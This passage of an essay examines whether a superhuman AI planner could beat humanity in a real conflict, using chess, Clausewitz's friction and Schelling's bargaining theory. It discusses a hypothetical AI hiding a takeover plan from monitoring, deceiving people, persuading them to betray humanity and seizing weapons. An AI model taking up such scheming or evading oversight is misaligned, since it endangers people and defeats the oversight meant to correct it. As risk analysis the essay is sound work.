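How long the AI could wait depends on how likely people are to discover its plan. Suppose it needs two years to prepare and has a constant chance of discovery each month. If that chance is 1%, the probability that it stays hidden throughout is about 79% (0.99^24). If it is 5%, the probability is only about 29%. The monthly chances are invented, but the calculation shows that people don't need to be good at spotting any particular deception if they have many chances to spot one. A system that understood their monitoring well might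 face a much lower risk, and the risk might fall as it learned more.

If people did notice, their advantage could be far larger than a queen. titotal imagines all the world's militaries fighting an AI that still depends on people for its electricity and computers, and remarks that it is hard to outthink a missile heading for your servers at 800 km/h. A commenter replies that the AI might be the one launching the missile, and might think so fast that people would seem almost motionless to it. Both scenarios are possible, and we can't tell from chess which is more likely. That depends mainly on what the AI controls when the fighting starts.

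### How much better than people could a planner be?

In noughts and crosses, no intelligence can beat a careful child, because the child already plays perfectly. The argument from chess therefore holds only if people are far from perfect at whatever decides real conflicts.

Katja Grace calls this room for improvement "headroom" in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a 2022 list of gaps in the argument that AI could destroy humanity. Some tasks, such as solving a Rubik's cube, have little headroom because people already do them about as well as possible. In others, people have already gained most of the value. A machine might design better forks, but if today's forks are 95% as good as a fork can be, nobody will benefit much. A task can also be so hard that more intelligence hardly helps. Grace doubts, for example, that AI could forecast the weather much further ahead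 than people can.

She expects more headroom where speed of thought is the bottleneck, or where people use inefficient methods, as they did for arithmetic before calculators. Competition can also leave a lot of headroom, because each improvement is useful until the opponent matches it. Overall, she guesses there is a lot of headroom, but she doesn't think this is obvious.

Miles is more confident. He suggests in Shapira's interview *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator* that humans may be the least intelligent species capable of building a technological civilisation. The usual reasoning is that our ancestors started building one about as soon as they could, so there is no reason to think evolution had reached a limit on intelligence. A commenter on titotal's post compares humanity's performance in real life to a four-year-old's in their third game of chess.

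*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* gives a reason to expect less from superior planning. A superintelligent adviser to a paperclip factory would probably recommend cheap metal, good equipment and economies of scale, as a human consultant would. Its advice might be better, but the factory would still have to turn metal into paperclips.

Yudkowsky approaches the question through what people can rule out. His article *Rich domain* calls an area of activity rich, relative to human intelligence, if it meets two conditions:

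1. It has too many possible strategies, with too little pattern, for people to search for all the best ones.
2. The known rules do not let people easily prove that some outcome is impossible.

Noughts and crosses on paper meets neither condition. Yudkowsky ranks chess above it, Go above chess, and real-world noughts and crosses above all three. The child can avoid losing only while both players stick to the game on paper. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists other ways to win a real game of chess, such as bribing the referee, drugging the opponent or moving a piece while nobody is looking. On this view, most of the room for a superior planner to do better lies outside the part of the problem that people have studied.

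A lone king in chess shows why the second condition matters. We can prove from the rules that it can't win. Nobody can prove the same about an AI confined to one building, because nobody has a complete list of the actions it could take.

But being unable to rule out a winning strategy is not evidence that one exists. Yudkowsky's definition is deliberately cautious, because he wants engineers to notice whenever their safety depends on an AI having few options. Many physical connections also don't guarantee many useful moves. In the Arbital article's example, a pebble thrown on Earth has a gravitational effect on the Moon, but we don't expect any AI to be able to use it.

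A superior player may not need strange moves. According to *The way AGI wins could look very stupid*, chess computers won with moves that people could understand but found ugly, using much the same piece values people had worked out in the 18th century. If so, an AI that wins a real conflict might rely less on unknown technology than on ordinary methods carried out with fewer mistakes.

A superior planner also doesn't need to be close to perfect. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* makes this point about engines. Its author notes in the discussion that people can solve some composed chess problems hundreds of moves deep because every move is forced, while the computer fails because it has too many alternatives to search. Stockfish still beats those people at chess. Small advantages can also add up. A side with a 55% chance of winning each of 101 independent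 encounters has about an 84% chance of winning most of them. Real battles are not independent, though, and losing an early one can end the war.

### Does intelligence win outside games?

Grace doubts that intelligence reliably beats other advantages. She points out that elephants don't rule gnats, that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people with an average IQ, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major political force. She rejects the explanation that people are too similar in ability for the effect to show. In chess, she puts the gap between the best and worst players at about 2,000 Elo points, which may be as large as the gap between an amateur and random play.

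She thinks people are powerful mainly because they share knowledge and work together. A genius in the Stone Age might spend all day getting a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. We should therefore not expect an AI somewhat smarter than one person to outdo a whole society.

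This objection is good against a single system slightly smarter than people, but much weaker against many copies working together. Grace expects AI to be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, and she thinks the total amount of mental work matters most. Systems that together amount to little more than one von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems equal to a million modern civilisations probably could. The chess argument doesn't distinguish between these cases, because each side in chess makes one move at a time.

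### Friction and numbers

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought against Napoleon, used the word "friction" for what makes real war differ from war on paper. "Everything in war is very simple, but the simplest thing is difficult," he wrote in *On War*, published in 1832 after his death. His example is a traveller who expects to finish a journey in four or five hours but finds no fresh horses at the next station, then bad roads, and then darkness. An army consists of many people, any of whom can cause such a delay.

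Suppose a plan has 20 steps and each fails 5% of the time for reasons nobody could have foreseen. The whole plan works with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%, no matter how clever the planner is. If every step has a backup that fails independently at the same rate, the probability rises to about 95%. A better planner is more likely to think of the backups, but they require people, equipment and time. A failed step may also reveal a plan that depends on secrecy. Unforeseen failures therefore tend to favour the side with more resources, especially against a weak opponent who needs a long plan to go right the first time.

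Limits on prediction have a similar effect. If small errors in a forecast double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately makes the forecast useful for only about ten more days. When events behave like this, a brilliant planner can't see much further ahead than a competent one and has to keep reacting. Reacting quickly still helps, but a campaign planned years ahead is much less plausible.

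Clausewitz also in effect estimated how large a handicap a great general could overcome. He could find only two victories in modern European history over an army at least twice as large, both by Frederick the Great of Prussia. By Clausewitz's figures, Frederick won with 25,000 men against 50,000 at Rossbach, and with 30,000 against 80,000 at Leuthen. Clausewitz concluded that even the most talented general would find it very hard to beat an army twice the size of his own. This is a much larger handicap than queen odds, which gave titotal only 30% more material, and titotal agrees that 30% more people would not be enough.

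The estimate depends on the armies having similar weapons and training. In 1532, fewer than 200 Spaniards captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in front of thousands of his followers. They had horses, steel weapons and the advantage of surprise, and the conquest that followed also depended on local allies and epidemics. The Spaniards were not more intelligent than the Incas. The example shows that a small force can overcome a much larger one when it has technology the other side has never seen, but it doesn't show that intelligence alone can produce that technology in time.

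### New weapons, deception and persuasion

A planner in a real conflict can invent new technology, whereas a chess player can't invent a new piece. Of the differences from chess, this one could help a better planner most. In Yudkowsky's parable, Humman argues that even a superintelligence would need as many experiments as people do, and would need people to carry them out. Tessa points to AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which researchers once had to work out slowly with X-rays. She also mentions viruses designed by an AI model, some of which worked on the first attempt.

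These examples show that better prediction can replace some experiments. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that people had already measured, so its success doesn't show that an AI could skip experiments in a field with little data. *The way AGI wins could look very stupid* argues that if tiny robots were a practical way to take over the world, some group would probably be trying to build them already. That is weak evidence against the idea, since people may not know how to build them.

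Deception also favours the better planner, as it does in poker and Stratego. It can go much further in a real conflict, because the players can hide that there is a conflict at all.

The effect of persuasion is less clear. Unlike chess pieces, members of the human coalition could change sides, and titotal counts betrayal among the things that help the more intelligent side. A persuasive AI could recruit people or turn governments against each other. But people decide whom to trust by reputation, law and shared interests. Grace imagines AI systems that speak very persuasively but gain little power because everyone knows they want it for pointless ends, though she thinks there would be a constant risk of somebody giving in.

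### Nobody gets a practice match

KataGo's adversary lost many games before it learned to win. A rogue AI would not get to practice on a series of wars. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes an essay on controlling AI systems that compares the AI with a red team, people who test the safeguards by trying to defeat them. The red team can learn from a failed attack and try again, but an AI that tries and fails may get caught, which would leave it much worse off.

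Clausewitz thought that only experience of combat could really reduce friction, and considered peacetime manoeuvres a feeble substitute. By that standard, both sides would be beginners, because humanity and a superhuman planner would never have fought each other before. The AI could still practise parts of the conflict, such as breaking into computers or persuading people, without starting a war.

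The lack of practice favours whichever side can survive its first mistakes. That is probably people if they still have most of the resources and can recover from a defeat. If the AI can win with a single surprise attack, people have no chance to learn from their mistakes.

Chance also helps whichever side would otherwise lose, which could be a clever AI with few resources or a badly outmatched humanity. Clausewitz compared war to a game of cards, where luck gives a weaker player a better chance than they would have in chess.

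### When both sides would rather avoid a fight

In chess, one player's loss is the other's gain, but the American economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that "most conflict situations are essentially bargaining situations". Opponents usually share an interest in avoiding the worst outcomes, and he thought their interests are completely opposed only in a war of extermination.

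Schelling's example is two trucks carrying dynamite that meet on a road wide enough for only one. Suppose that if one driver goes ahead and the other backs up, the first gains 1 point and the second loses 1. If both back up, neither gains anything, and if both go ahead, each loses 10.

| | The other driver backs up | The other driver goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **You back up** | 0 | −1 |
| **You go ahead** | 1 | −10 |

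Going ahead is worthwhile only if the other driver goes ahead less than 10% of the time. A driver who can predict the other's choice perfectly will back up if the other is sure to go ahead. The less intelligent driver then wins by being stubborn or by having no reverse gear.

For this reason, Schelling denied that intelligence, skill in debate or military strength is always an advantage in bargaining. A sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is. But a better planner can use these tricks too, for example by building a system that carries out a threat automatically. It might even find a way to make its opponent's threat harmless. So bargaining doesn't consistently favour either side. Language models' behaviour in crisis simulations doesn't settle the question, since they mostly bargained with each other.

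Aims also matter more in a real conflict than in a game, where the rules define winning. Grace points out that almost any goal would be easier to achieve for someone who ruled the world, but taking over is usually far too difficult to be worth trying. An AI with limited aims might prefer a deal. If its aims required everyone's death or all of humanity's resources, there would be little to negotiate, and the conflict would be closer to chess.

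Some people hope that even a vastly superior AI would find a deal attractive because of comparative advantage, the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. A reader of Yudkowsky's parable cites people at DeepMind who use this argument. Tessa replies that the costs of trade, such as transport and checking the goods, can exceed the gains. More importantly, the principle compares trade with no trade, not with taking the other side's land. She says that if modern Russia found a portal to a world of hunter-gatherers, it could get rich faster by driving them off their land than by trading with them. A deal would hold only if the AI cared about people, or if people could make taking their resources more trouble than it was worth.
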